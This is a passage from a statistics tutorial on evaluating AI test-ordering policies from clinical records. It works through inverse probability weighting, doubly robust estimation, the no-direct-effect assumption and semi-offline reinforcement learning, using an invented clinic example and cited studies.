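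Inverse probability weighting can also fail on short sequences of decisions. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated an AI's choice of clot-preventing drugs after a stroke, using 44,894 patients from a Korean registry. Each patient had only two decisions, yet the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.2% of the records, and the largest weight was $9.8 \times 10^{14}$. To produce that weight in two steps, the fitted probabilities of the physicians' actual choices must have been around one in 30 million each. A registry of this size is too small to estimate probabilities that low, so part of the problem was probably the fitted model of physicians' decisions.

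### Fitting and checking the ordering probabilities

At the clinic, the analyst estimates the ordering probability by dividing once per triage group, 120 by 600 and 320 by 400. With longer histories, the analyst trains a model, such as a logistic regression, to predict each decision from what was on record just before it. *Adherence to antiretroviral therapy and drug resistance impact evolving viral suppression*, a study of children and adolescents with HIV in western Kenya, used this approach for missing viral-load tests. Its weights at the second visit combined the probability of a test result at the first visit, the probability of returning, and the probability of a result at the second. Weighting is easier than imputation, which simulates the missing results. It needs only a model of whether the data are complete, whereas imputation needs a joint model of all the missing values (Seaman,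 White and colleagues, 2012, *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting*). However, weighting is generally less precise.

For flexible models, von Kleist and colleagues advise cross-fitting, which means fitting the model on one part of the records, using it to weight another, and then swapping the parts. Otherwise the model could fit the recorded orders so closely that it assigns each a probability near 1. All the weights would then be near 1 and would no longer provide the correction.

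One check on the fitted probabilities is whether they are calibrated. Among decisions with a fitted probability of about 20%, clinicians should have placed the order about 20% of the time. Errors matter most when probabilities are low, since fitting 1% when the true probability is 2% doubles the weight from 50 to 100. Errors also multiply across steps, so if every fitted probability is 0.84 and the true probability is 0.80, a ten-step weight is 39% too low.

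A calibrated model can still give the wrong weights. Suppose an analyst at the clinic forgets the triage rating and assigns every patient a testing probability of 44%, the overall rate. This model is perfectly calibrated, since 44% of patients did get the test. But every tested patient now has a weight of 2.27, and the estimate is $70/0.44 = 159$ errors per thousand, or 15.9%, the same as with no correction. A balance check would catch the mistake. It compares the weighted records with the full cohort on everything recorded before the decision, and here the weighted group would be 27% low-risk, while the full cohort is 60% low-risk. With the right weights, the shares agree. The check can't show whether the groups also match on unrecorded facts.

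The weights should also average about 1 over all records, counting unusable records as zero. At the clinic they add up to exactly 1,000. In Rhee's registry, the largest weight alone would make the average exceed 20 billion.

A model that predicts orders more accurately can make the estimate worse. Von Kleist cites a study in which specialists with a financial stake in an on-site laboratory had up to eight times the odds of ordering a common test. Suppose half of the clinic's low-risk patients saw doctors who test 38% of such patients, half saw doctors who test 2%, and which doctor a patient saw was unrelated to the patient's health. Adding the doctor's identity to the model would improve its predictions, but the low-risk weights would become 2.6 and 50 instead of 5, and the effective sample size in that group would fall from 120 to 23. The estimate is unbiased with either model, so the analyst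 should leave the doctor out. But if the doctors who test more also see sicker patients, leaving the doctor out would bias the estimate. The analyst may not be able to tell from the records which case applies.

The standard error should account for the uncertainty in the estimated weights. One way to do this is to resample the patients many times and refit the ordering model each time. *Dealing with indeterminate outcomes in antimalarial drug efficacy trials* used 200 resamples for this purpose. Pei and colleagues kept their fitted models fixed while resampling, so their intervals are probably too narrow.

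### Normalizing and clipping the weights

Suppose that only one record in 1,000 matches the candidate policy, with a weight of 1,024. If that patient's diagnosis was wrong, the estimated error rate is 102%, and if it was right, the estimate is 0%. Normalizing prevents impossible values by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat{J}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i\, C_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}.$$

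The normalized estimate always lies between the lowest and highest cost among the usable records, and it usually varies much less from sample to sample, but it is biased in small samples. With a single usable record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's cost under the clinicians' care. With more records, a rare but heavily weighted kind of patient may be missing, and normalizing shifts their share of the weight to more common kinds. The bias shrinks as the number of records grows. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a defense of an earlier treatment policy, calls the normalized estimator "biased although consistent" and acknowledges that its confidence interval may also be biased.

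Clipping caps the weights. If the clinic's analyst caps them at 3, each tested low-risk patient stands for three people instead of five, and the estimate without normalizing is $(6 \times 3 + 64 \times 1.25)/1000 = 9.8\%$. The standard error falls from 1.5 points to 1.1, but the estimate is 1.2 points too low, and collecting more records under the same cap would not fix that. Normalizing the clipped weights gives 12.9%, which is partway back to the uncorrected 15.9%, and the standard error is still about 1.5 points. The clinic's weights are too small for clipping to be worth the bias it adds. Clipping makes more sense when a few very large weights dominate the estimate. An analyst should then report the estimate under several caps, because a conclusion that depends on the cap has little support in the data.

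Capping the ratio at each step of a sequence still allows the product of the ratios to become large. Pei and colleagues limited each ratio to between 1/20 and 20, which changed 47% of the ratios. The product can still reach 8,000 after three steps, and the effective sample size was 1.9 even after this clipping. Rhee capped weights at 10 in an estimator that also used an outcome model (a fitted prediction of the cost). The resulting estimate differed from the outcome model's estimate by 0.055, about eight times the improvement over physicians that Rhee was trying to verify.

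At a second hospital, Pei and colleagues changed the policies instead of the weights. They blended each candidate policy with the fitted model of clinicians' decisions until no ratio exceeded 20 and the effective sample size in the validation set was at least a tenth of the number of patients there. This made the weights usable, but the estimates describe the blended policies, which follow clinicians' decisions more closely than the original policies would.

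## Doubly robust estimation

Weighting uses cost data only from patients whose tests match the candidate policy. For a policy that tests everyone at the invented clinic, this leaves out the 560 untested patients, even though their triage ratings help predict how often a diagnosis from the test would be wrong. Doubly robust estimation starts with such a prediction for every patient and uses the weights to correct it.

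### The outcome model on its own

An outcome model, $\hat m(H)$, predicts a patient's cost under the candidate policy from her recorded history. For a policy that tests everyone, the analyst fits the model to the tested patients, applies it to all patients, and averages the predictions:

$$\hat J_{\text{OM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat m(H_i).$$

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the direct method. At the clinic, the diagnosis was wrong for 5% of tested low-risk patients and 20% of tested high-risk ones. Applying these rates to all 600 low-risk and 400 high-risk patients gives an overall error rate of 11%, which is the true value. Like weighting, the method assumes that tested and untested patients with the same history would have the same average cost if tested.

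The direct method never divides by a small probability, so its estimates usually vary less from sample to sample than those from weighting. In *Comment*, one of four replies to a critical simulation study, Tan (2007) imagines two black boxes, one containing a correct outcome model and the other a correct ordering model. A statistician who may open only one should choose the outcome model for precision. But Tan concedes that this situation may never occur, since every model people build is wrong when there are many variables.

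A wrong outcome model can also mislead the analyst without warning. Suppose the clinic had tested only three of its 600 low-risk patients. Each of the three would have a weight of 200, and the analyst would see a large standard error. A regression fitted almost entirely to high-risk patients would still produce predictions for low-risk ones, but its standard error would be calculated as if the regression had the right form. Tan calls this implicit extrapolation. He adds that ordering models are easier to check, because every record shows whether clinicians ordered the test, while the outcome model can be compared only with the costs of tested patients.

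If the outcome model doesn't use the history, the direct method does no better than dropping the untested patients. At the clinic, such a model would predict 15.9% for everyone.

### Correcting the predictions

The doubly robust estimator adds a weighted average of the outcome model's errors on tested patients:

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m(H_i) + \frac{A_i}{\hat e(H_i)}\big(C_i - \hat m(H_i)\big)\right].$$

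An untested patient has $A_i = 0$ and contributes only her predicted cost. A tested patient also contributes the difference between her actual and predicted cost. This difference is multiplied by her weight because she represents untested patients like her.

Suppose the clinic's analyst takes an error rate of 10% from the test's manufacturer and predicts it for everyone. This model expects 12 wrong diagnoses among the tested low-risk patients, who had 6, and 32 among the tested high-risk patients, who had 64. With the right ordering probabilities, the correction is

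$$\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{6-12}{0.2} + \frac{64-32}{0.8}\right) = \frac{-30+40}{1000} = 1\%,$$

and the estimate is 10% plus 1%, or 11%.

If the outcome model is right but the analyst leaves the triage rating out of the ordering model, every patient gets a testing probability of 44%. The predicted numbers of wrong diagnoses still match the actual ones in both groups, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 11%. If both models are wrong, there are 26 more wrong diagnoses than predicted, each with a weight of $1/0.44$. The correction adds 5.9 percentage points, and the estimate returns to the uncorrected 15.9%.

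| | Outcome model right (5% and 20%) | Outcome model wrong (10% for everyone) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering model right (20% and 80%) | 11% + 0% = 11% | 10% + 1% = 11% |
| Ordering model wrong (44% for everyone) | 11% + 0% = 11% | 10% + 5.9% = 15.9% |

The general proof is short. Take all patients with the same history, and let $e$ be their true ordering probability and $m$ their true average cost if tested. With no unobserved confounding, the tested patients among them also have an average cost of $m$. For fixed fitted models, the average contribution of the whole group is therefore

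$$\hat m + \frac{e}{\hat e}\,(m - \hat m).$$

If the outcome model is right, the second term is zero and $m$ remains. If the ordering model is right, the ratio is 1, $\hat m$ cancels, and $m$ again remains. Averaging $m$ over all histories gives the policy value. Subtracting $m$ from the expression gives the bias when neither model is exactly right:

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{e(H)}{\hat e(H)} - 1\right)\big(m(H) - \hat m(H)\big)\right].$$

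The bias is an average of products, with one factor for each model's error. In the clinic's bottom-right cell, the product is $-0.545 \times -0.05 = 0.027$ for low-risk patients and $0.818 \times 0.10 = 0.082$ for high-risk patients. The average weighted by group size is 0.049, which accounts for the gap between 15.9% and 11%.

The product of two small errors is much smaller than either one. If every weight is 10% too high and the outcome model's predictions are 2 percentage points too low for everyone, weighting alone gives an estimate 1.1 points too high and the outcome model alone gives one 2 points too low. The doubly robust estimate is off by 0.2 points. But the product can be large when ordering probabilities are low. In an example from Tan, the true probability is 0.01 and the fitted one is 0.001. With the same 2-point outcome error, the bias for those patients would be 18 points.

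The product of the two models' errors also explains why slow-learning models can be good enough. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, note that under mild conditions the fitted models' errors need only shrink somewhat faster than $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of records. At exactly that rate, 16 times as many records would halve each model's error and cut the product to a quarter, and the sampling error would also fall to a quarter. Flexible machine-learning models often learn too slowly to be used alone here, but the product of two such errors can be small enough to ignore.

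### From surveys to reinforcement learning

Survey statisticians had the basic formula long before it was called doubly robust. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007) traces it to Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, who in 1976 corrected regression predictions with weighted errors. Survey designers knew the selection probabilities, so only the outcome model could be wrong. In 1994, Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao independently proposed a more general version for regressions with missing data.

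Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins (1999) showed that an estimator of this kind remains consistent if either model is correct. Bang and Robins (2005) recommended such estimators for routine use because they give the analyst "two chances to get nearly correct inferences" (quoted in Kang and Schafer).

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) applied the method to off-policy evaluation for single decisions, such as which advertisement to show a visitor, and Jiang and Li (2016) extended it to sequences of decisions. Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018) developed a general theory for using flexible machine-learning models in such estimators. Kallus and Uehara (2020) combined these ideas in double reinforcement learning, which von Kleist and colleagues apply to test ordering.

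### Several tests in a row

When a policy makes several decisions, each new result changes the expected cost, so the analyst needs a prediction at every step. The Q-function, $Q^t(H^t, A^t)$, is the expected final cost for a patient with history $H^t$ and order $A^t$ if the candidate policy makes all later decisions. The value function, $V^t(H^t)$, is the expected cost if the candidate policy makes this decision too, so it is an average of the Q-function over the orders that the policy might place:

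$$V^t(H^t) = \sum_a \pi_\alpha(a \mid H^t)\, Q^t(H^t, a).$$

With the terms rearranged, the estimator that von Kleist and colleagues use is

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat V^1(H_i^1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_i^t\Big(\hat V^{t+1}(H_i^{t+1}) - \hat Q^t(H_i^t, A_i^t)\Big)\right].$$

Here $\rho_i^t$ is the product of the probability ratios up to step $t$, and $\hat V^{T+1}$ is the actual cost $C_i$ of the final diagnosis. The first term is the prediction when the patient arrives. Each later term is the change in the prediction after a test result comes in, multiplied by $\rho_i^t$. If the models are right, these changes average to zero. To include test costs, the analyst adds each test's price at the step where it arises.

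Suppose the candidate policy orders troponin for every patient with chest pain, and angiography for the quarter whose troponin is high. Diagnoses are wrong for 10% of patients with low troponin, who need no further test. Among patients with high troponin, diagnoses are wrong for 30% of those who get angiography and 50% of those who don't. The candidate policy's error rate is then $0.25 \times 30\% + 0.75 \times 10\% = 15\%$. Clinicians order troponin for 80% of patients, then angiography for 25% of those with a high result and none of those with a low one.

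A patient who has a high troponin result, then angiography, then a correct diagnosis contributes

$$0.15 + 1.25\,(0.30 - 0.15) + 5\,(0 - 0.30) = -1.16.$$

With a wrong diagnosis she would contribute 3.84. Neither number makes sense as one patient's error rate, but the estimate uses only the average over all patients. If clinicians had skipped the angiography, the weight for the last term would be zero and she would contribute $0.15 + 0.19 = 0.34$. Plain weighting would discard her record, but the doubly robust estimator still uses the prediction on arrival and the troponin result.

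The analyst fits the Q-functions backwards, starting with the last decision:

1. Regress the final cost on the history and order at the last step. For high troponin, this gives 30% with angiography and 50% without.
2. Run the candidate policy on each history and look up the predicted cost of its choice. This gives 30% after high troponin and 10% after low.
3. Use these values, in place of the actual costs, as the targets for a regression on the history and order one step earlier. For patients who had troponin, this gives 15%.

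Longer sequences repeat the second and third steps until they reach the first decision. Averaging $\hat V^1$ over all patients gives the sequential direct method.

Regressing the final cost on the first order would give an error rate of 18.75% instead of 15%, because three quarters of patients with high troponin went without angiography. Their final costs therefore reflect a decision that the candidate policy would not have made.

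With backward fitting, an error in a late Q-function enters the targets for all the earlier ones. The usual guarantee is also harder to satisfy, because either the ordering probabilities must be right at every step or the Q-functions must be. The full product of ratios still weights the last term, so long sequences remain a problem, although the weight now multiplies a prediction error instead of the whole cost.

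### How much each record moves the estimate

An influence function assigns each record a value that, divided by the number of records, is roughly how far that record moves the estimate. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, explain that in large samples an estimator's error is approximately the average of these values. The analyst can therefore get a standard error by squaring each record's value, averaging the squares, dividing by the number of records and taking the square root.

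For a single test, when both models are right, the influence function of the doubly robust estimator is

$$\varphi = m(H) - J + \frac{A}{e(H)}\big(C - m(H)\big).$$

At the clinic, a tested low-risk patient with a wrong diagnosis has an influence of $0.05 - 0.11 + 5 \times 0.95 = 4.69$, so her record raises the estimate by almost half a percentage point. An untested low-risk patient has an influence of $-0.06$. The six tested low-risk patients with wrong diagnoses account for 58% of the estimator's variance.

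Tan describes this as the efficient influence function, so no well-behaved estimator can have a lower variance in large samples without assuming something about the form of either model. The improvement over weighting depends on how well the history predicts costs. At the clinic, the standard error is about 1.5 points with either method, because the triage rating is a weak predictor of whose diagnosis will be wrong. If the record predicted wrong diagnoses perfectly, the doubly robust standard error would fall to 1.0 points, as low as if all 1,000 patients had been tested.

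### Why flexible models need cross-fitting

The outcome model needs cross-fitting as much as the ordering model does, because a flexible outcome model can fit the noise in its training records so closely that no correction remains. Suppose the clinic's analyst uses a model that memorizes whether each tested patient was wrongly diagnosed and predicts 15.9% for anyone else. Its errors on tested patients are all zero, so the correction is zero even with the right weights. The estimate is the 70 wrong diagnoses in the records plus 15.9% of the 560 untested patients, or 15.9% overall.

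With cross-fitting, the analyst might divide the patients into five groups, fit both models to four of them, and use those models to compute the contributions of patients in the fifth. Repeating this for each group gives every patient a contribution from models fitted without her record. The memorizing model now predicts 15.9% for everyone, which is a poor prediction, but its errors are now visible. Weighting them correctly gives a correction of $-4.9$ points and an estimate of 11%. When patients have several decisions each, all of one patient's decisions should stay in the same group.

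von Kleist points out that ordinary machine-learning projects have a further safeguard, since researchers can measure a model's performance on test data with known answers. Nobody has the true policy value to compare an estimate with, so the analyst depends more on the models' assumptions.

### Two slightly wrong models

Kang and Schafer used a simulation to test what happens when both models are only slightly wrong. The population had a true mean of 210, and about half the values were missing. The recorded values averaged 200 and the missing ones 220. Four traits determined each person's value and its chance of being recorded. The analyst saw distorted versions of these traits and fitted ordinary linear and logistic regressions to them. The distortions lost no information, so the data were missing at random (MAR), but both regressions had the wrong form.

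Neither regression looked wrong. In one sample of 200 people, the outcome model explained 81% of the variation in recorded values, and standard checks showed few problems. Each wrong model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from the correct model.

The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people. The weighted estimates use normalized weights.

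| Which models were right | Doubly robust | Outcome model alone | Weighting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.81 |
| Ordering model only | 1.75 | 1.72 | 1.81 |
| Outcome model only | 1.49 | 1.17 | 12.10 |
| Neither | 157.21 | 1.72 | 12.10 |

The doubly robust estimator performed as intended when either model was right. When both were wrong, its error was 157, far worse than the error of about 10 from averaging the recorded values. A few extreme samples inflated the 157, but the median error was also poor, at 5.3 compared with 1.2 for the outcome model alone. Kang and Schafer tried several other doubly robust designs, but none beat the outcome model alone. The best divided the fitted probabilities into five classes and added them to the outcome model as predictors, which reduced the error to 2.10.

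Robins and colleagues reran the simulation and found that extreme weights were the cause. In one sample the doubly robust estimate was $-2{,}213$ because of one person whose true weight was 39 but whose fitted weight was 17,068. The bias formula would multiply that person's outcome error by about 440. They pointed out that Robins and Wang had warned in 2000 that plain outcome modelling may be preferable when weights vary this much, and they suggested that the example's result came from luck or "cherry-picking". To show this, they swapped the recorded and missing halves of the same population. The outcome model's typical error was now 5.2, compared with 3.0 to 3.4 for all the doubly robust estimators they tried. Weighting without normalization, which had done worst in their rerun of the original simulation, now did best, with an error of 2.5.

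Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Rejoinder*, replied that they had expected to demonstrate the benefits of using two models. They had based the example on a real study of dieting among adolescent girls, and resisted looking for another when the results surprised them. They also explained that the outcome model did well because its predictions were too low for some people and too high for others, and these errors nearly cancelled among the half whose outcomes were missing. This cancellation was luck, and an analyst with real records couldn't know whether to expect it.

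In another reply, Ridgeway and McCaffrey added an interaction between two variables to the simulation, and the doubly robust estimators then clearly outperformed the plain regression. In the rejoinder, Kang and Schafer objected that the comparison allowed a flexible ordering model but no improvement to the outcome model. The interaction was obvious in the data, and including it nearly removed the regression's bias. In their reply, Tsiatis and Davidian suggested a hybrid that uses the outcome model alone for people whose fitted ordering probability is below a threshold, and the doubly robust formula for everyone else.

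Test-ordering records often resemble Kang and Schafer's population more than Bang and Robins's simulation, where the method worked well and the fitted probabilities stayed between 0.25 and 0.5. The basic formula, like weighting without normalization, can return impossible error rates, so it is risky when the weights are as extreme as those in Rhee's stroke registry.

One remedy is to use the weights when fitting the outcome model and then average its predictions, with no separate correction. This is still doubly robust for standard regressions with an intercept. With a logistic regression, the estimate also stays between 0% and 100%. At the clinic, even a model that predicts the same rate for everyone would predict 11%, because the weighted records average 110 wrong diagnoses per thousand. In the simulation with both models wrong, this method's error was 3.3, compared with 157 for the basic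 formula.

Robins and colleagues also recommend fitting several ordering models and several outcome models and computing the estimate for every pair. If an ordering model is right, all the estimates that use it should agree, apart from sampling error. Of the clinic's four estimates, those in the top row agree, but those in the bottom row differ by 4.9 points, which shows that the flat 44% is wrong. When the weights vary widely, though, the estimates may be too noisy to reveal such a disagreement.

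### The assumption that both models share

Having two chances to get a model right protects against choosing the wrong form for one of them, but not against a reason for testing that is missing from the record and also affects the cost. Kang and Schafer call the missing-at-random assumption the foundation of doubly robust methods, and acknowledge that it is unrealistic in many applications.

In the earlier example, doctors order a test because a patient looks grey but don't record the reason. Suppose the test is wrong more often for such patients. An outcome model fitted to tested patients would then predict too high a cost for untested patients with the same history. A better fit would not help, because it would only make the model more accurate about tested patients. The ordering model would correctly give the share of patients with each history who were tested, but grey-looking patients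 would have been more likely to be tested than others with the same history. Weighting by that share would therefore leave too many grey-looking patients in the weighted group.

Both models would then contain the same mistake, so neither could correct the other. In large samples, estimates from the outcome model, the weights and the doubly robust estimator would all converge to the same wrong value. An analyst comparing several well-fitted pairs of models would find that their estimates agreed closely.

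## The no-direct-effect assumption and the estimators it allows

A policy that tests only the invented clinic's high-risk patients would leave all 600 low-risk patients untested. Weighting by exact agreement therefore discards the 120 low-risk patients whom clinicians did test. Yet their records contain everything needed to score the policy, because each of these patients would have gone home as "healthy" without a test, and her label shows whether that would have been wrong. If the test itself did not change the patient, an analyst can hide the test result and keep the record. This condition is the no-direct-effect assumption (NDE).

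### What a test can change

Let $U(a)$ be a patient's underlying values if clinicians order the set of tests $a$, and let $Y(a)$ be her label. The underlying values include every result that a test could reveal, whether or not anyone orders it. NDE requires

$$U(a) = U(a') \quad\text{and}\quad Y(a) = Y(a') \quad\text{for all sets of tests } a \text{ and } a'.$$

Under the no-direct-effect assumption, ordering a test only adds a value to the record. If the assumption fails, an unordered test may have no single result to recover, because the result could depend on what else clinicians did to the patient.

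A troponin test takes a small blood sample and does not affect the heart, so NDE should hold almost exactly. The assumption is less safe during a long stay in intensive care, where frequent blood draws can make a patient anemic and change her later blood counts.

The assumption is harder to defend for angiography. Von Kleist and colleagues list bleeding, infection and low blood pressure among its possible effects. If a patient bleeds after angiography, her next blood count will be lower than it would have been, and hiding the angiography from the candidate policy does not correct that count. The analyst could include the expected harm in the policy value by adding it to the price of the test, but the later results in the record would still reflect the bleeding.

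A harmless test can also change the outcome by leading to treatment. Suppose 1,000 patients had heart attacks and the label is death within 30 days. Clinicians tested a random half of them and treated everyone they tested. Of the 500 treated patients, 50 died, as did 100 of the other 500. The candidate policy tests nobody, and its classifier predicts survival for everyone. With no tests there would be no treatment, so about 200 patients would die and the classifier would be wrong for 20%. An analyst who assumes NDE hides the 500 test results, keeps all 1,000 records and counts 150 deaths, which gives an error rate of 15%. Exact agreement uses only the 500 untested patients and gives the correct error rate of 20%.

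This problem does not arise for a diagnosis of a condition already present on arrival. If a patient was having a heart attack when she arrived, no later test or treatment can change that fact, although whether anyone discovers it may depend on testing, which is a separate problem. Treatment can still alter the results of later tests, as when a blood thinner given in the evening changes a clotting test the next morning. NDE is therefore most believable for conditions present on arrival and for tests done in the first few hours, before treatment has had much effect.

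The records allow a partial check. If NDE and no unobserved confounding (NUC) both hold, tested and untested patients with the same history should have the same mix of labels. At the clinic, 10% of low-risk patients have the disease whether or not they were tested. In the heart-attack example, however, 10% of tested patients died, compared with 20% of untested ones. A gap like this shows that at least one assumption has failed, but not which one. Treatment may have saved the tested patients, or clinicians may have tested the stronger ones. Equal rates support the assumptions but don't prove them, because two failures can cancel out.

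### Three approaches to the same records

Von Kleist and colleagues distinguish three approaches to evaluating a candidate policy, which differ in their assumptions and in which past patients they can use.

The weighted and doubly robust estimators described so far belong to offline reinforcement learning. They judge a sequence of orders by patients who received those orders and no others, so the recorded costs already include any effect of the tests. This approach needs NUC but not NDE. Its overlap condition is that clinicians sometimes gave the order that the candidate policy would give, for every history the policy could reach:

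$$\pi_\alpha(a \mid h) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_\beta(a \mid h) \ge \varepsilon \quad\text{for every reachable } h \text{ and some fixed } \varepsilon > 0.$$

The evaluation of hourly blood tests by Cheng and colleagues was of this kind.

Missing-data methods rely on NDE and work in two stages. The analyst first recovers the joint distribution of all test results and labels, as if clinicians had tested every patient for everything. The candidate policy then runs on these complete patients, seeing each result only when it orders the test. In symbols,

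$$J = \sum_{x,\,y} \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[C(\pi_\alpha) \mid X(1)=x,\, Y=y\big]}_{\text{run the policy}} \; \underbrace{P\big(X(1)=x,\, Y=y\big)}_{\text{recover the full data}}.$$

One way to recover the full data is to keep the fully tested patients and weight each by one over the probability of receiving every test. This requires overlap, meaning that for every possible combination of results, clinicians sometimes ordered every test. When the records are divided into hourly steps, some patients must have received every test in every hour, and no hospital tests this often. Multiple imputation can avoid this requirement by assuming that values change smoothly between readings, but it is burdensome for scans because filling in a missing one means generating every pixel.

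The missing-data approach also allows one kind of violation of NUC. Clinicians' orders may depend on an earlier value that is missing from some records, because the value's effect on the next order can be estimated from fully tested patients. The approach cannot correct for a reason for ordering that no record contains, such as a patient's grey complexion.

Von Kleist and colleagues developed the third approach, semi-offline reinforcement learning, for cases where both NUC and NDE hold. It uses every patient who received all the tests the candidate policy would have ordered, and hides the results of any additional tests.

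Each approach can evaluate the policy of testing only high-risk patients, which has a true error rate of 14%. The standard errors below are for weighting with known ordering probabilities.

| Approach | Assumptions | Tests a patient must have had | Usable records | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline reinforcement learning | NUC | Exactly the policy's | 800 | 1.25 points |
| Missing data, fully tested patients | NDE and a weaker form of NUC | All of them | 440 | 1.95 points |
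| Semi-offline | NUC and NDE | At least the policy's | 920 | 1.18 points |

The missing-data approach does worst because it weights each tested low-risk patient by 5 and ignores the 480 untested ones, even though the candidate policy wouldn't test them. The semi-offline approach weights all 600 low-risk patients by 1 and the 320 tested high-risk patients by 1.25. These groups have 60 and 64 wrong diagnoses, so the estimate is $(60 + 64 \times 1.25)/1000 = 14\%$.

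If both NUC and NDE fail, no method can recover the policy value from the records alone. When an analyst is unsure which assumptions hold, von Kleist and colleagues advise using several approaches and comparing the estimates. In the heart-attack example, the gap between 15% and 20% would show that something was wrong.

### Which records count

Von Kleist and colleagues illustrate the difference with a patient who could have one measurement at each of two steps, with values of 0.6 and 0.9. A candidate policy might order neither measurement, only the first, only the second, or both. The table shows which of these four choices a record can help evaluate when the analyst uses weighting.

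| What clinicians measured | Offline reinforcement learning | Missing data | Semi-offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both | All four choices | All four choices |
| Only the second | Only the second | None | Neither, or only the second |

When clinicians measured only the second value, their record cannot be used to simulate a policy that selects the first measurement, because its value, 0.6, is missing. The record can still be used for a policy that selects no measurements or only the second. Adding rows for patients who had only the first measurement and patients who had neither would give 16 combinations of record and choice. Offline reinforcement learning and the missing-data approach can each use 4 of them, and the semi-offline approach can use 9.

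The advantage can be much greater with more tests. In the earlier example of ten tests, each ordered independently for half of patients, about one record in 1,000 has all ten results. If the candidate policy orders just two tests, records that match its orders exactly are equally rare, but one patient in four received at least those two. The semi-offline weight is then 4, compared with 1,024 for either of the other approaches.

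The advantage shrinks as the candidate policy orders more tests, and the three weighted estimators are identical for a policy that orders every test. At the clinic, all three would use the same 440 patients to evaluate a policy of testing everyone. NDE therefore helps most when the AI would cut back on overused tests, and helps little when it would order tests that clinicians neglect.

The extra records may also be the ones where NDE is most doubtful. In the earlier chest-pain example, clinicians ordered troponin for 800 of every 1,000 patients, and 50 of those 800 went on to angiography. If the candidate policy orders troponin for everyone and never orders angiography, exact agreement uses 750 records and the semi-offline approach uses 800. The 50 extra records all come from patients who had angiography. An analyst could compromise by requiring exact agreement on angiography while hiding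 extra blood tests. This would lose some precision but would require NDE only for the blood tests.

### Replay, block and reweight

The semi-offline procedure starts by replaying the candidate policy on each past patient. Suppose a record contains a troponin result and a chest X-ray but no angiography. If the agent orders only troponin and then stops, the X-ray stays hidden, and the analyst scores the diagnosis the classifier makes without it.

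If the agent asks for angiography instead, the replay blocks the request, as in the uncorrected method that gave 15.4% at the clinic. The difference is that the analyst now corrects for the blocking. Let $A'^t$ be the tests ordered in the replay at step $t$, and $H'^t$ the history that the agent has seen by then. The actual orders and the full recorded history are $A^t$ and $H^t$. The expression $A^t \ge A'^t$ means that clinicians ordered every test in $A'^t$ and possibly others. The weight is

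$$\rho = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\alpha(A'^t \mid H'^t)}{\pi'(A'^t \mid H'^t, A^t)}}_{\text{corrects the replay's choices}} \; \underbrace{\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A^t \ge A'^t\}}{\hat\pi_\beta(A^t \ge A'^t \mid H^t)}}_{\text{corrects the mix of patients}}$$

where $\pi'$ is the policy that the replay follows with blocking in force, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With $C'$ as the misclassification cost from the replay, the weighted estimate is the average of $\rho\,C'$ over all patients and replays.

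For a policy that always makes the same choice for the same history, a blocked request gives the record a weight of zero. Until then, the left-hand fraction is 1 and the weight equals the right-hand fraction. The left-hand fraction matters when the policy chooses at random. Suppose a policy tests each high-risk patient at the clinic with a probability of one half. Its error rate in this group would be halfway between 20% and 45%, or 32.5%. On a tested patient, the replay has a weight of 1.25 if it orders the test and 1 if it doesn't. On an untested patient, the replay can only go without the test. The policy would go without it half the time, but the blocked replay always does, so the left-hand fraction is one half. On average, the 320 tested patients contribute $160 \times 1.25 \times 0.20 = 40$ wrong diagnoses from replays that order the test and $160 \times 0.45 = 72$ from those that do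 not. The 80 untested patients contribute $80 \times 0.5 \times 0.45 = 18$. The total is 130 out of 400, which is 32.5%.

The right-hand fraction uses the full history $H^t$, including results hidden from the agent, because clinicians knew those results and may have acted on them. If a doctor ordered angiography because of an abnormal X-ray, the ordering model must include the X-ray result even when the candidate policy never orders an X-ray. Leaving it out would introduce unobserved confounding into the analysis, even though the records contain the confounder.

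### When extra tests lead to a dead end

A record that covers the tests a policy orders at one step may not cover the tests it orders later. Suppose the candidate policy orders a blood test first and angiography second. Half of the clinicians began with the blood test alone, and half of their patients later had angiography. The other clinicians ordered a CT scan along with the blood test, and none of their patients later had angiography, so records with a CT scan cover the policy's first order but can never cover its second.

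The formula above would estimate the cost here at about half its true value. Every patient had at least the blood test, so the first step has a weight of 1. At the second step, only a quarter of all patients can continue, and each gets a weight of 2, so the weights add up to half the number of patients.

Von Kleist and colleagues therefore define overlap by looking ahead. At each step, clinicians must sometimes have ordered at least what the policy wants, in a way that leaves its later orders possible too. This condition is weaker than the other two approaches' conditions, because it holds whenever either of them does. A more general weight lets the analyst choose which covering records to use, by replacing the right-hand fraction with

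$$\frac{\pi_{\text{id}}(A^t \mid A'^1, \dots, A'^t, H^t)}{\hat\pi_\beta(A^t \mid H^t)}.$$

The analyst chooses the distribution $\pi_{\text{id}}$, assigning no probability to orders that lead to a dead end. In this example, $\pi_{\text{id}}$ would put all its probability on the blood test alone. Patients who had only the blood test at the first step would get a weight of 2, and those who then had angiography would get another factor of 2, so the weights would again average 1. Requiring exact agreement and using fully tested patients are also special cases of this formula. The simpler weight is correct if every record that covers the policy's current order can also lead to its later ones.

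### Adding the Q-function

As in ordinary doubly robust estimation, a Q-function predicts the final cost, and the weights correct its errors. The inputs to the semi-offline Q-function are the orders made in the replay and the full recorded history. It needs the hidden results for the same reason the ordering model does.

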